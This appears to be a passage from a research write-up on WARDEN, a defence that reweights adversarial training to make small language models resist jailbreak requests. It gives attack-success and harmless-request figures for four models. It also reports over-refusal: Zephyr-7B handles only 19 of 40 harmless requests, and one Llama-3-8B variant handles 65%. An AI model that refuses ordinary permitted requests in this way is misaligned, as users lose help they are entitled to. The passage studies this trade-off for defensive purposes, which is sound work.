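Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 40 harmful requests, either stated directly or disguised in one of three ways, one written by people and two found by automated search. The table shows the average percentage of attacks that succeeded when λ was solved again at every step. The last two columns show the percentage of 40 harmless requests that the model handled properly.

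| Model | Base method | No defence | Base | With WARDEN | Harmless, base | Harmless, with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | 85.0 | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 85.0 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 85.6 | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 11.3 | 10.6 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 5.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |

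WARDEN helps most where the base method leaves many successful attacks. On Mistral-7B it halves the number of attacks that succeed against CAPO, with almost no loss of usefulness. On Zephyr-7B it nearly halves them too, but the model then handles only 19 of the 40 harmless requests, down from 39. Zhang and colleagues discuss such over-refusal mainly for Llama-3-8B, where a version of WARDEN that gradually learns λ stopped every attack but handled only 65% of harmless requests. The Zephyr-7B result is worse, at 48%. A model can always resist more attacks by refusing more often, so the attack figures mean little without the last two columns.

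The two Llama models were already hard to attack, and adversarial training made little difference. There were so few test requests that one extra success changes the direct-request result by 2.5 points, so the differences for Llama-3-8B could easily be due to chance.

Results depend heavily on the strength of the reweighting. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 20.6% when λ was solved for at every step, 36.9% when it was learned gradually, and 53.6% when it was held at 5. The last result is worse than CAPO without WARDEN. Results also got worse when ε was too large, probably because a few extreme examples then dominated training.

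### Refusing unseen attacks is not the same as handling unfamiliar text

These models were trained against changes to embeddings but tested on attacks made of words, so their resistance extends beyond the exact perturbations used in training. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that Fu and others (2025) showed that training against short adversarial additions to a prompt also protects against much longer ones. WARDEN's protection is limited because giving more weight to the hard examples in a training set doesn't prepare a model for attacks that resemble none of them.

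In all these tests, someone is trying to make the model misbehave, and the model succeeds by refusing. Under ordinary distribution shift, such as a doctor's hurried notes or a question in an unfamiliar dialect, nobody is attacking the model and it needs to answer correctly. A model that became more cautious about unusual wording might handle these inputs worse.

The closest evidence on ordinary accuracy comes from the standard knowledge tests that Zhang and colleagues used to check for side effects, including ARC, on which FreeLB had done very well. After CAT, all four models scored about 1 to 1.5 points lower on ARC's easy part, and adding WARDEN with λ solved at every step lowered each score slightly further. There is little reason to expect CAT to help with science questions, because it perturbs harmful requests, whereas FreeLB perturbs examples of the task being improved. None of these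 tests changes the source or style of the questions, so the effect of embedding-space training on how models of this size handle unfamiliar text remains unmeasured.
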